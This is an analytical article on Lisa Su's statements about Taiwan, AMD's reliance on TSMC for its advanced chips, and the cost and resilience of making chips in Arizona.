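# Lisa Su on Taiwan, AMD's dependence on TSMC, and supply risk for AI chips

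## How AMD came to depend on TSMC and Taiwan

Lisa Su has been chief executive of Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) since 2014. She was born in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, and grew up in New York. AMD is an American company that designs processors for PCs and servers. It also designs AI accelerators, chips built for training and running AI models, under the name Instinct.

AMD is a fabless company, meaning that it designs and sells these chips but pays other companies to make them in fabs, factories that build circuits on round slices of silicon called wafers. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the largest foundry, or maker of chips to other companies' designs. In its February 2026 annual report, AMD said that TSMC produces all its wafers for processors and graphics chips "at 7 nanometer (nm) or smaller nodes". A process node is a generation of chipmaking technology, and a smaller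 number means a newer one, so this covers all of AMD's most advanced products. Most of TSMC's advanced production is in Taiwan, which China claims and has not ruled out taking by force.

AMD depends on one company, TSMC, and through it on one place, Taiwan. This dependence developed in stages. AMD decided to stop owning fabs ten years before it made the decision that tied its best chips to Taiwan.

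### From Dresden to Taiwan

AMD's founder, Jerry Sanders, used to say "Real men have fabs", a boast quoted at the start of Axios' 2018 interview *CEO Lisa Su on building the new AMD*. By 2008 the fabs were draining AMD's cash, the Los Angeles Times (2008) reported. That October, AMD (2008) announced that it would move its manufacturing, including two fabs in Dresden, Germany, into a new company with ATIC, an investment company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi. AMD kept 44.4 percent. ATIC paid $2.1 billion for the rest, including $700 million directly to AMD, and the new company took over about $1.2 billion of AMD's debt. The new company took the name GlobalFoundries in March 2009, according to eWeek's *AMD, ATIC Launch Chip Manufacturing Company Globalfoundries*.

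Under the deal's wafer supply agreement, AMD had to buy its processors from GlobalFoundries, with limited exceptions, along with a share of its other chips where GlobalFoundries was competitive. So AMD gave up its fabs without gaining the main advantage of being fabless, the freedom to choose the best foundry. The deal did not move AMD's production toward Taiwan either, since the existing fabs were in Germany and the partners planned to build the next one in New York State.

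In these years TSMC made the custom chips that AMD designed for Microsoft's and Sony's game consoles and, for a long time, AMD's graphics chips too. AMD's processors stayed with GlobalFoundries until that company stopped pursuing the newest manufacturing nodes. On August 27, 2018, it put its 7nm program "on hold indefinitely" (GlobalFoundries, 2018). Its chief executive, Tom Caulfield, said that fewer fabless customers were designing for the newest nodes and that the company would spend its money on improving 14nm and 12nm instead. AMD's technology chief, Mark Papermaster, announced the same day that AMD would "focus the breadth of our 7nm product portfolio" on TSMC, as eWeek reported.

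Details in *AMD's 7nm CPUs & GPUs To Be Fabbed by TSMC* (Smith and Shilov, 2018) suggest that AMD's move to TSMC was more deliberate than a rush to replace a lost supplier. AMD had already picked TSMC for its first 7nm graphics chip and its next server processor, and it had received working silicon from TSMC for the processor design due in 2019. Only one chip that AMD told Smith and Shilov about was in development for GlobalFoundries' 7nm process, and it had not reached tape-out, the point at which a finished design goes to the fab. They also noted that AMD's wording, "the breadth", does not mean "all", and thought AMD might be keeping Samsung as an option.

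In January 2019, AMD and GlobalFoundries amended their wafer supply agreement to let AMD buy wafers at 7nm and newer nodes from any foundry without one-time payments or royalties, according to the company statement in AnandTech's *AMD Amends Wafer Supply Agreement with GlobalFoundries*. GlobalFoundries remained the exclusive supplier at 12nm and larger nodes until another amendment ended that exclusivity in 2021 (AnandTech's *AMD and GlobalFoundries Update Wafer Supply Agreement*). GlobalFoundries still sells AMD wafers at 12nm and 14nm, with capacity and prices set through 2026.

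Su inherited a fabless company that was still bound by contract to its former fabs. Since January 2019 the contract has let AMD use any foundry for its newest processors and graphics chips, and AMD has used TSMC for all of them.

### Su's reasons

Su has defended both AMD's exit from manufacturing and its choice of TSMC. Axios reported her view that making its own chips had held AMD back by adding technical uncertainty and financial risk. "That was part of the inconsistency in the company, frankly," she said. Her view is consistent with AMD's finances in 2008. But it supports using a foundry in general, and applies as well to staying with GlobalFoundries as to choosing TSMC.

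Su made her case for TSMC in Stratechery's *An Interview with AMD CEO Lisa Su About Solving Hard Problems*, from June 2024. She said that high-performance processors need the best manufacturing partner, and that making chips at the newest nodes takes a scale GlobalFoundries did not have. Each new node costs a great deal to develop and equip, and a foundry can only recover the money over a very large number of wafers. She called the end of GlobalFoundries' 7nm program "a very good decision for both of us". GlobalFoundries gave much the same account in 2018, when it wrote that some of its customers needed "more manufacturing scale than GF can provide alone", which suggests Su was not just being polite about a company that still supplies AMD.

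If making chips at the newest node requires scale, only a few companies will ever do it. That scale would explain both the quality Su wants from TSMC and the concentration that worries people.

She also tied TSMC to AMD's largest design bet, chiplets. A chiplet is a small piece of silicon that does part of a processor's work; AMD packages several together where competitors used to make one large chip. Smaller chips improve yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. If ten specks of dust land on a wafer and each ruins the chip it hits, they can destroy a fifth of the chips on a wafer that holds 50 large ones, but at most 2.5 percent on a wafer that holds 400 small ones. Su said AMD did not want "big humongous chips that didn't yield and were very expensive". She answered "Not at all" when the interviewer asked whether the wafer supply agreement had forced the idea on AMD, as a way to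 split one product between GlobalFoundries and TSMC.

When asked how much of AMD's lead over Intel came from its own designs and how much from TSMC's process, Su said the two were "inextricably linked". She explained that a company taking a lot of design risk wants "rock-solid" manufacturing technology, so that it knows where to spend its effort. By that reasoning, AMD could take a risk on chiplets because it wasn't also taking one on manufacturing. That was a good reason to choose TSMC, but it also means AMD has developed its designs around one supplier's technology, which makes it harder to leave.

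### One accelerator, step by step

AMD's Instinct MI455X, launched in July 2026 (AMD, 2026), illustrates the company's dependence on Taiwan. It has 320 billion transistors on a mix of 2nm and 3nm silicon, and 432 gigabytes of memory.

1. Design. AMD directs its research and development from the United States, with further engineering teams in other countries. This step does not need Taiwan, although the engineers work to TSMC's specifications from early on.
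2. Wafers. TSMC prints the 2nm and 3nm pieces, since it makes all of AMD's graphics wafers at these nodes. This is the step people usually have in mind when they talk about dependence on Taiwan, where TSMC has concentrated its newest production.
3. Memory. An accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor and feed it data. Here the leading country is South Korea, whose "pivotal dominance" Taiwan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) acknowledged in presenting a book on the industry.
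4. Advanced packaging. The silicon pieces and the memory stacks have to become one unit, with wiring between them far finer than a circuit board allows. TSMC's main method is CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate): the pieces sit side by side on a thin wired layer, the interposer, which in turn sits on a substrate that connects to the board. TSMC does this work mainly in Taiwan.
5. Assembly and test. AMD uses two Taiwanese firms, Siliconware Precision and King Yuan Electronics, and two joint ventures with Tongfu Microelectronics of China, which handle most of the volume across its products. AMD places these partners only in "the Asia-Pacific region", so the nationality of a firm does not settle where a particular Instinct chip goes.
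6. Servers. The MI455X goes into Helios, a rack that also holds AMD's processors and networking chips. AMD bought the server maker ZT Systems in March 2025, kept the designers, and sold the factories that October to Sanmina, an American manufacturer. Sanmina is now its preferred partner for building complex AI systems, according to AMD's *Form 10-K/A* (2026). This work can happen far from Taiwan.

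Wafers must be packaged before they can be used in accelerators. If the packaging line is in Taiwan, a wafer made elsewhere, such as at TSMC's Arizona fab, has to be flown there first. Packaging is also a bottleneck. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, put TSMC's monthly capacity targets at 165,000 wafers for 3nm and 125,000 for CoWoS packaging, and wrote that CoWoS orders were spilling over to other companies. BCG, a consulting firm, predicted in 2024 that assembly, test and packaging would spread beyond mainland China and Taiwan. That would help, but the forecast covered the whole industry, and accelerators need the most difficult kind of packaging.

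Haver Analytics argued in February 2026 that TSMC's projects abroad reinforce Taiwan's position, because leading-edge research, pilot runs and the know-how for nodes below 7nm stay on the island. "Reinforce" seems too strong, since a working fab abroad can keep making its existing chips if Taiwan is cut off, at least while its supplies last. But the point about know-how holds. If new nodes start in Taiwan and reach other countries later, AMD, which wants the newest node for each accelerator, will keep needing Taiwan for its latest product even as production of older ones moves abroad.

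Some of AMD's dependence lies outside Taiwan. In its August 2026 quarterly report, AMD named memory, interposers and substrates among the parts that only a few suppliers make, and described an industry-wide memory shortage. It added that missing rack parts could delay deliveries even when its own chips arrive on time. Using TSMC fabs in other countries reduces AMD's reliance on Taiwan but not on TSMC.

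### Why AMD cannot simply switch foundries

A chip design has to be reworked before a different foundry can make it, because each foundry has its own transistors and its own rules for the width and spacing of wires. Even "3nm" refers to different technologies at different foundries. To move a design, engineers have to redo the physical layout, tape it out again, wait for test chips, fix what fails, and then raise the yield until the product is profitable. Yield depends on the design, the process and the packaging together, and the process belongs to the foundry, so much of what AMD has learned at TSMC would not carry over. Su told Stratechery that AMD starts thinking about which technologies will be ready before a product exists as a concept, and that the whole cycle can take five years or longer. AMD warns its investors that changing manufacturers could mean delays, lower yields and poorer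 performance.

AMD said that the 2018 switch did not require it to change its product plans, but its main 7nm chips had been designed for TSMC from the start. The switch shows that AMD can change its plans for future chips when it has prepared for years, but it is little evidence of whether AMD could move a chip that is already in production.

AMD also has few alternatives to TSMC. In 2023 only TSMC, Samsung and Intel could make logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) below 10nm at commercial scale, according to the Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023). Samsung and Intel have since become more credible alternatives. Both had 2nm products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But Intel's was a laptop processor and Samsung's was a phone chip, and neither proves that its maker could produce large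 AI accelerators in the numbers that AMD sells. TSMC itself had no spare capacity on its 3nm and 5nm lines in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce that Focus Taiwan reported.

### How much of the world's advanced chipmaking is in Taiwan

Taiwan is usually said to make "more than 90 percent" of the most advanced chips. DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026) gives this figure for Taiwan, while *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026) gives it for TSMC alone. Both date from April 2026, so the figure is current, but it means little without a definition of "most advanced". TSMC's share also can't be treated as Taiwan's, because TSMC now has fabs abroad.

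An older report from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, gives a similar figure for a defined category, with 92 percent of the world's manufacturing capacity below 10nm in Taiwan and 8 percent in South Korea. The association's later study with BCG gives Taiwan a lower share, 69 percent of the world's capacity for logic chips below 10nm in 2022, with the remaining 31 percent in South Korea, as Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead* reported. The study forecast 47 percent for Taiwan and 28 percent for the United States by 2032.

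The 69 percent is the best figure to use because it is clear what it measures. It is a share of capacity, which the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) counts in wafers that fabs can start per month. The share is based on where the fabs are located, regardless of who owns them. The figure is four years old and doesn't measure the value of the chips or how many of them work.

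That figure is probably too low for AMD's accelerators, because Taiwan's share tends to rise as the definition narrows. Van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* gives TrendForce estimates of 68 percent for everything at 16/14nm and below, but 80 percent for processes that use extreme ultraviolet light, the technique behind the newest nodes. The 2nm and 3nm silicon in an MI455X fits the narrower definition. All of these capacity figures also leave out the packaging that an accelerator needs after its wafers are made.

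## 2022 to 2024: more locations, but no commitment to another supplier

The US government offered to pay for fabs at home because it was worried about Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking. The CHIPS Act, which President Joe Biden signed in August 2022, gave the Commerce Department about $50 billion for semiconductor factories and other investments. The subsidies could lead foundries to build in the United States, but the new fabs would also need customers, and AMD was an obvious one.

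On December 6, 2022, Lisa Su attended TSMC's celebration in Phoenix of the arrival of the first advanced chipmaking equipment at its Arizona site. TSMC listed her among the notable guests, along with Biden, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Apple's Tim Cook and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Su said AMD would buy chips from the Arizona fabs and called the investments "critical for both the semiconductor industry and our extended ecosystem", as Data Center Knowledge reported.

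The first fab was due to start 4nm production in 2024 and the second 3nm production in 2026. Patterson (2022) wrote in *Apple, AMD Back TSMC's Tripled Investment, Tech Upgrade in Arizona* that the second would then make the most advanced chips in the United States. But TSMC began mass production at 3nm in Taiwan in 2022, so Arizona would be about four years behind even if everything went to plan. In its annual report for 2022, TSMC put the cost of the two fabs at about $40 billion and their combined output at over 600,000 wafers a year, or roughly 50,000 a month. That is less than a third of the monthly target that IDC's Zeng later gave for TSMC's 3nm wafers alone. Su had promised to take some of AMD's chips from a second location that would produce less than Taiwan and use older technology.

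### July 2023: the Nikkei interview

Su traveled to Asia in July 2023, when Korean media were reporting that AMD might move production of AI chips to Samsung. In Taipei she declined to discuss specific orders but called TSMC "an important partner", according to Tom's Hardware's *Lisa Su Swats Down Samsung Foundry Rumors*. She said "we could not do it without the partnership with TSMC" about the MI300, the Instinct accelerator that AMD planned to launch later that year. She also asked reporters, "Do you believe Korea media?", which DIGITIMES took as an indirect denial.

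Later that week, in Tokyo, she sounded more open to using other foundries. Nikkei Asia (2023) published its interview with her on July 21 under the headline "AMD will consider 'other' partner foundries to TSMC", with a subheading that described AMD as open to diversifying "amid Taiwan risks".

The fullest quotations outside Nikkei are those that Zafar gave in *AMD CEO Willing To Buy Chips From Fabs Other Than TSMC*. Su said AMD would consider "other manufacturing capabilities" to "ensure that we have the most resilient supply chain", meaning one that keeps delivering when a site or a route fails. She welcomed new manufacturing in the United States and Japan, and wanted to use sites "across different geographies to give us some flexibility". She also stressed that AMD had no such move planned, according to Design & Reuse's *Could AMD use IFS?*

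Su doesn't mention Taiwan, China or war in any of these quotations. The phrase "amid Taiwan risks" is Nikkei's. Zafar went further and wrote that Su had "a potential conflict in Taiwan" on her mind and wanted to limit its effects. He cited her remark about "different geographies" as proof, but she could equally have meant earthquakes or shipping delays. Neither Zafar nor Tom's Hardware printed Nikkei's questions, so it is also unclear from the quotations whether she avoided the subject of war.

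It is also unclear whether she meant other companies. The quoted phrase is "other manufacturing capabilities", and "besides TSMC" is the reporters' paraphrase. Some readers took her to mean Samsung or Intel, but DIGITIMES's *TSMC deployments minimize geopolitical risks* pointed out that TSMC was also expanding abroad. Her two examples, the United States and Japan, don't settle the question, because TSMC and other companies were building in both countries. Intel and Samsung had American projects, and Japan had the chipmaker Rapidus. In a Nikkei Asia interview published four days after hers, Rapidus's chief executive said it was in talks to supply American technology companies.

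### The classified briefing

Su also attended a classified briefing on China and Taiwan that July. It became public in February 2026, when Tripp Mickle reported it in a New York Times investigation, *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, which the Spokesman-Review reprinted. According to Mickle, Raimondo arranged the briefing because she was frustrated. She had found foundries willing to build in the United States but was struggling to find companies that would buy enough of the chips. She asked CIA director William Burns and Avril Haines, who oversaw the US intelligence agencies, to brief chief executives on the latest findings.

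Su, Cook and Huang went to a secure room in Silicon Valley, and Cristiano Amon of Qualcomm joined by video. Burns and Haines told them that China's military spending could mean a move on Taiwan in 2027. Admiral Philip Davidson, who then led US forces in the Indo-Pacific, had given a similar timeline in March 2021, when he told the Senate that the threat could materialize within six years. According to American intelligence assessments made public in 2023, China's president, Xi Jinping, had told his military to be ready to invade by 2027. That order did not mean he had decided to attack, and Mickle noted that many defense planners doubted China could move so soon.

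Cook told officials afterward that he slept "with one eye open". Mickle reported no reaction from Su. Mickle did not say when in July the briefing took place, so it may have come before or after her Nikkei interview, and his account does not connect the two. Su had promised to buy from Arizona seven months earlier, so she was already talking about other locations before the secret briefing.

The companies still placed no significant new orders for American-made chips, six people close to the industry told Mickle. Intel and Samsung, which needed customers to meet the terms of their CHIPS Act grants, lost a combined $2.3 billion of that money. Mickle described the companies as a group and did not say what AMD ordered. In September 2023, Su said AMD would be "one of the early users" of TSMC's Arizona fab (FTV News, *AMD chief Lisa Su endorses TSMC despite Arizona woes*, 2023), but using that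 fab would not have helped Intel or Samsung.

### The Code Conference exchange

Nilay Patel of The Verge interviewed Su on stage at the Code Conference in late September 2023. He published the transcript as *AMD CEO Lisa Su on the AI revolution and competing with Nvidia*. It includes his questions as well as her answers, so it is better evidence than the Nikkei quotations.

Patel asked whether AMD still relied on TSMC while it waited for the new American fabs. Su said AMD was very happy with the partnership and called TSMC "the best in the world" at leading-edge technology. Patel then suggested that TSMC was AMD's only option and asked whether AMD could diversify away from it.

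"I think the key is geographical diversity," Su answered. She said "nobody wants to be in the same place" because of "natural risks that happen". She credited the CHIPS Act with bringing new plants to the United States and said AMD would do some of its manufacturing there.

Su did not answer Patel's question about diversifying away from TSMC. She talked about geographical diversity, which AMD could have while still buying all its advanced chips from TSMC, half from Taiwan and half from Arizona. She may have had good reasons to answer that way. Saying no would have shown TSMC that AMD had no other supplier to turn to, and a yes would have been hard to defend when AMD had no plan to move.

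Patel hadn't asked about war, so Su wasn't dodging a question about it. "Natural risks" could mean earthquakes and storms, or just the risk that naturally comes with having everything in one place. She touched on politics a little later, when Patel asked about a new chip from the Chinese company Huawei. She said AMD could take "a balanced approach" to "these geopolitical matters", but she was talking about its sales to China and did not mention Taiwan. She could hardly have discussed on stage what she had heard in July, because it was classified.

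### A second location and a second supplier

AMD's supply would be more resilient if TSMC also made AMD's chips outside Taiwan (a second location) or if another foundry could make AMD's most advanced chips (a second supplier). The two protect against different problems.

| What goes wrong | TSMC fab outside Taiwan | Another foundry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An earthquake or a blockade stops the fabs in Taiwan | Can keep making the chips it already makes, if AMD can get them packaged | Helps if its fabs are elsewhere and AMD already has designs ready for it |
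| TSMC's newest process is late or has poor yields | No help | Helps if the other foundry's process is good enough |
| TSMC raises prices or runs short of capacity | Some extra capacity, but from the same seller | Gives AMD another seller to go to |

Adding a supplier also takes more work than adding a location. A fab in Arizona that runs the same TSMC process can use largely the same chip design, although AMD still has to test the chips. To use another foundry, AMD would have to redesign them. Tom's Hardware gave two further reasons for staying with one foundry. Chip designers reuse blocks of circuitry across their products, which is harder when the products come from different foundries. A company that buys in bulk from one foundry also gets discounts and can have the process adjusted to its needs. Qualcomm uses several foundries, but it buys enough chips to make that worthwhile.

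Su understandably preferred to talk about where AMD's chips were made. AMD could get a second location by following TSMC to Arizona, but adding a second supplier would have taken years of work and weakened the partnership that she credited for AMD's success.

### Her replies about Intel

Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, was trying to turn Intel into a foundry for other companies. He had told Patel that he would love to see AMD's logo on one of Intel's fabs in Ohio, and Patel then asked Su how close he was to getting that. Su said that AMD was looking at "lots and lots of opportunities" for American manufacturing and that Gelsinger had "a very ambitious plan". She said AMD looks for the best manufacturing partners, and above all for one "really dedicated to the bleeding edge of technology".

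Su gave Patel criteria but did not say whether Intel met them. When he asked if TSMC had any competitor at the leading edge, she mentioned Samsung, Intel and "some activities in Japan", and said there were "lots of different options". She didn't say that any of them was good enough for AMD. The exchange could be read as an opening for Intel, but she made no commitment to use it.

In June 2024 Stratechery asked Su, "Is there ever a world where AMD fabs with Intel?" She replied that AMD was "very happy with our manufacturing relationships right now". Her answer covered only the present, so it did not rule out using Intel later, but it was cooler than the reply she had given Patel. When the conversation returned to Intel, she said the two companies compete in some areas and work together in others. Her examples of working together were industry groups that set standards for connecting chips,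 which have nothing to do with who makes AMD's processors.

By December 2024 Gelsinger had lost his job. At a dinner in New York on December 11, the editor of TIME asked Su who should replace him. She didn't name anyone and called it "a tough job", TIME (2024) reported. The editor also asked whether the Biden administration had encouraged her to merge AMD with Intel, and she said no.

That month TIME named her its CEO of the Year. In the accompanying profile, TIME (2024) listed Taiwan's security among the things outside her control that AMD's growth depends on, and described what an invasion would do to the supply of chips. Those points are the reporter's. Su's own remarks on geopolitics are about competition with China and American export controls. "You have to run faster," she said of that competition, and she wanted the United States to be "the most advanced semiconductor country". The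 profile doesn't record anyone asking her about an invasion, so her silence on the subject isn't evidence of evasion.

### The complaint that companies moved too slowly

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told Mickle that the administration's message was "This is crazy. We have to do something about it." Officials had been pressing it since the fall of 2021, when they gave semiconductor executives an earlier classified briefing. The executives were skeptical because the press had already reported much of the information, and they doubted that Xi would seize Taiwan when doing so would damage China's economy. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Sullivan told executives to reconsider. The industry's trade association then commissioned a confidential report, which estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would cut American output by 11 percent and that many of the biggest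 US technology companies had only several months of chips in stock.

Even so, TSMC had secured only enough orders to justify three of the six Arizona fabs it had in mind, and Intel and Samsung had none for their American plants. Customers did not want to pay extra for chips a generation older than Taiwan's. Another reason, Bill Wiseman of the consulting firm McKinsey told Mickle, is that executives expect a disaster in Taiwan to ruin their competitors too. This makes sense for AMD. If it alone paid more for American chips, it would be at a disadvantage to Nvidia every year that Taiwan stayed safe, and the United States as a whole would still be badly exposed.

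Su replied at the Code Conference that fabs are "long lead time things" and that the American industry "needed to be built five years ago". At the TIME dinner she estimated that the United States would need three to five years to make the most advanced chips, which means late 2027 at the earliest. She was right that building takes time. In July 2023 TSMC delayed its first Arizona fab to 2025 because it lacked skilled workers, a shortage that AMD could not have fixed by placing orders.

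But the officials were asking for orders, and foundries won't build fabs without them. If every customer waits for new capacity before ordering, that capacity is delayed. Su's insistence on the best technology also kept AMD in Taiwan, where, according to Mickle, an unofficial government rule requires TSMC to introduce its newest processes first. Intel and Samsung needed customers in order to keep their grants, but customers stayed away because the two companies' technology was behind.

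In AMD's defense, buying from Intel would have sent money to its oldest rival. A bad generation of chips would also have been a more immediate danger to AMD than a war that might never happen. That is a strong argument for keeping Instinct accelerators at TSMC, but a weaker one for keeping AMD's simpler chips there, since the company could have used those to try another foundry at less risk.

In April 2025, AMD was still getting its products from TSMC's plants in Taiwan, according to Fidelity's *AMD set to produce its CPU chip at TSMC plant in Arizona*. The first serious sign of a second supplier came in June 2026, when TrendForce (2026) relayed a Nikkei report that AMD was in talks for Samsung to make some of AMD's processors from 2028. TrendForce attributed Samsung's appeal to its spare capacity at a time when TSMC had too little.

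## 2025: production in Arizona and the price of resilience

In December 2022, Su promised to buy chips from TSMC's Arizona site. On April 14, 2025, AMD announced the "successful bring up and validation" of its fifth-generation EPYC server processors at the site (AMD, 2025). Bring-up means switching on the first chips from a fab, and validation means checking that they work as designed. AMD also announced that it had taped out and brought up its next EPYC processor, code-named Venice, on TSMC's 2nm process.

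AMD launched the fifth-generation EPYC in October 2024, according to DatacenterDynamics' *AMD unveils first 2nm Epyc CPU Venice*. TSMC's Arizona plant was therefore preparing to make a processor that AMD was already selling from Taiwanese production, while the two companies worked on its successor at a newer node.

### April: Taipei

Su was in Taipei the next day to speak at National Taiwan University. "We're ready to start production," she told reporters, Fidelity reported. She called Taiwan "a very important part" of a resilient supply chain and said that the United States was "also going to be important". She also said AMD would certainly make more AI servers in the United States, according to *AMD CEO says ready to start chip production at TSMC's plant* (Lee, 2025).

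The EPYC chips were the first that TSMC would make for AMD in the United States. Fidelity described them as the first AMD products made in the country, but GlobalFoundries had already made some of AMD's Ryzen PC processors in New York State.

During the talk, someone asked Su how Taiwan could compete in AI. She praised TSMC and the island's designers and manufacturers, then added, unprompted, that the United States relied on much of Taiwan's manufacturing ecosystem and that "trying to build resilience into that ecosystem is important", Taiwan News reported. This was franker than her answer at the Code Conference, where she had talked about geographical diversity without naming Taiwan. But she did not say what the resilience was for, and building it "into" Taiwan's ecosystem could mean strengthening the island's factories as well as adding others abroad.

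Reporters also asked how President Trump's tariffs were affecting AMD's supply chain. Trump had said two days earlier that he would announce a tariff rate on imported chips that week. Su called the situation "very dynamic" and said AMD was lucky to have "a broad and very deep set of partnerships", which would help it manage many of the problems. She didn't describe any effect on AMD's costs, products or plans, though with the rate still unknown, she may have had none to describe. Even with good supplier relations, someone in the supply chain still has to pay a tariff.

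### May: the Senate

On May 8, Su testified to the Senate Commerce Committee alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI and executives from Microsoft and the cloud company CoreWeave. In her written statement, *Testimony for the Record*, Su (2025) argued that the United States needed both "wafer manufacturing at the most advanced nodes" and advanced packaging. When Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester asked which policies would help with supply chains, Su said that wafers, packaging and the final testing of systems all needed "a footprint in the United States", with allies supplying the rest.

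The Senate Commerce Committee's official record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), includes one exchange about TSMC. Senator Bernie Moreno thanked Su for having chips made in America and added that it was "a little bit long overdue", a complaint Biden's officials also made. He then asked whether AI in the United States depended on having the highest-performance chips "made here". Su answered that the country "absolutely" needed the highest-performing chips and the whole ecosystem for making them. She did not say that the best chips had to be made in America, and AMD's best chips were made elsewhere.

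Su gave the CHIPS Act polite but limited praise. In the hearing, she said it had been "certainly helpful in raising the profile of chips", and that American manufacturing had made a good start with much left to do. In writing, she told Senator Amy Klobuchar that earlier legislation might have given too little weight to chip design, packaging and talent. She first asked for targeted tax incentives and refundable research credits for design. These would directly help AMD, which designs chips, but would not add any wafer production outside Taiwan. Her second request, for money to develop packaging in the United States, was much more relevant to resilience.

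With that request, Su gave the plainest warning about geography in her testimony. She wrote that most high-end packaging capacity was in Asia and that this was "a growing risk for both commercial and national security applications". Her use of "Asia" followed the wording of Klobuchar's question, which had mentioned Southeast Asia.

Neither the senators' written questions to Su nor her answers mentioned Taiwan. Senator Maria Cantwell gave her a chance to bring it up by asking, "What are you most concerned with when it comes to your supply chains?" Su replied that AMD wanted trade policies that didn't hamper the building of American fabs, then repeated her written statement almost word for word. Apart from trade policy, she named no supplier, place, part or event that worried her. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, got the same question and named unstable prices. Su avoided the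 question, although companies often answer such questions with prepared text.

Cantwell also asked how tariffs and supply disruptions would affect AMD's plans. Su wrote that building American fabs would take years and that it was "not viable to have 100 percent of semiconductor manufacturing in one location". Because the tariffs were meant to bring manufacturing to the United States, her remark can be read equally well as a warning about relying on Taiwan or as a warning against trying to make everything in the United States, and she may have intended both.

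*Senate hears AMD CEO on Taiwan's semiconductor importance* (2025), from Taiwan's TVBS News, reported that Su had told lawmakers Taiwan was "a critical bulwark" against China's progress in AI. Her opening statement, written testimony and written answers contain no such claim, and neither does her reply to Senator Ted Cruz, who asked whether America or China was winning. She told Cruz that America was ahead in chips and that China was catching up by other means. TVBS News may have merged the hearing with her remarks afterward to Taiwan's Central News Agency, in which she did call Taiwan an indispensable partner.

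### July: "more than 5% but less than 20%"

Su said on July 23 that chips from Arizona would cost AMD "more than 5% but less than 20%" more than similar ones from Taiwan, according to Bloomberg's *AMD CEO Says Chips From TSMC's US Plant Cost 5% to 20%* (2025). She was speaking at an event in Washington on the Trump administration's AI plan.

The full exchange is in Speak's *Winning the AI Race Part 3*, a machine-made transcript of the event. One of the hosts suggested that the United States could not compete on cost, and Su agreed that "we're gonna pay a little bit more." He asked whether the difference was roughly 50 percent or 20 percent. She rejected 50 and gave her range. When he tried to narrow it, she settled on "low double digits", which usually means about 10 to 13 percent. Headlines that said "up to 20%" therefore made the premium sound larger than she did.

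She had also just said that yields were "equivalent" in Arizona and Taiwan. This matters for the price because a fab charges for wafers, but AMD sells only the chips that work. If an Arizona wafer cost 12 percent more and yielded 10 percent fewer working chips, each working chip would cost about 24 percent more (1.12 divided by 0.9). With equal yields, the premium per working chip is the same as the premium per wafer. Su gave no yield figures, and she was speaking before AMD had received chips from Arizona in volume. But AMD has good reason to watch yields closely, and the 4nm process was no longer new.

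Her range describes the price AMD pays rather than TSMC's production costs. She did not say which products it covered or whether it included packaging and air freight between Arizona and Asia, and she did not mention tariffs. A 15 percent tariff on chips from Taiwan would more than offset a 12 percent premium for Arizona chips, unless customs officials also charged it on Arizona chips returning from packaging in Asia. TSMC also had CHIPS Act money for its Arizona fabs, so the premium could be higher without subsidies.

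Outside estimates vary partly because they measure different things. Thubron's *AMD CEO Lisa Su says US-made TSMC chips cost up to 20%* cites 2023 reports that TSMC would charge about 30 percent more for US-made chips. It also cites a March 2025 TechInsights study, which estimated that processing a wafer in Arizona cost TSMC only 10 percent more than in Taiwan. The study found that labor cost 200 percent more, but a highly automated fab needs few workers.

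Su's "low double digits" is similar to the TechInsights figure, but hers is a percentage of the price AMD pays, while TechInsights measures the increase in TSMC's costs. Suppose a wafer costs TSMC $10,000 to process in Taiwan and sells for $20,000. If processing it in Arizona cost $1,000 more, the increase would equal 5 percent of the price. If AMD paid 12 percent more, TSMC would collect an extra $2,400. Some of the remaining $1,400 could go toward construction, which TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, has named as one reason that chips cost more outside Taiwan. The two figures can therefore both be right, and AMD may be paying for more than the extra cost of running the fab.

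### How much the premium matters

Silicon is only part of the price of a finished chip, so the premium is a smaller percentage of that price than of the silicon's cost. The table uses invented prices for an AI accelerator and a PC processor.

| Premium on the silicon | Accelerator sold for $20,000, with $2,000 of silicon | PC processor sold for $300, with $60 of silicon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $100, or 0.5% of the price | $3, or 1% of the price |
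| 12% | $240, or 1.2% | $7.20, or 2.4% |
| 20% | $400, or 2% | $12, or 4% |

Su made a similar argument to Bloomberg Television after the event. She said American production was "a very good investment for us to make" when the extra cost was averaged over everything else needed to build computing infrastructure, according to How to Buy American's *AMD CEO says U.S.-made TSMC chips are more expensive, but worth it*. A data center also needs memory, networking, cooling and a building, so the extra $240 in the middle row would be an even smaller share of the total cost.

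That argument is convincing for a customer who buys the whole system and badly wants it delivered. On stage, Su said that "everybody wants a GPU" (a graphics processor, the type of chip in AMD's Instinct line) and that buyers wanted assurance of supply. But AMD pays for the silicon, not the building, and if it can't raise its prices, the $240 comes out of its profit. The argument is weakest for cheap CPUs, where silicon is a larger share of the price and buyers care more about small price differences. The AMD chips that TSMC was preparing to make in Arizona were CPUs.

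### Her reasons for paying it

Su's main reason in the Bloomberg interview was the pandemic, when chip shortages held up production in many industries. She said companies had learned from it to choose supply chains for reliability and resilience as well as "the lowest cost". She added that the work "to encourage semiconductor investment" had been helpful, so she still saw a role for incentives.

The pandemic is a politically safe example of supply risk because it can be discussed without mentioning China. But its shortages came largely from a jump in demand that fabs everywhere struggled to meet. Spare capacity or larger stocks in Taiwan would have helped as much as a fab in Arizona, because relying on a single location is the main problem only when something disrupts that location.

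She came closer to this in an interview with WIRED. She was "absolutely, 100%" in favor of bringing chip manufacturing back to the United States and tied it to national security as well as the economy, according to HotHardware's *AMD CEO Dr. Lisa Su Discusses NVIDIA Rivalry, AI Strategy And More*. She admitted that the higher price was a barrier and said people would have to change how they thought about it. National security has the most obvious connection to Taiwan, but she does not make that connection in HotHardware's account.

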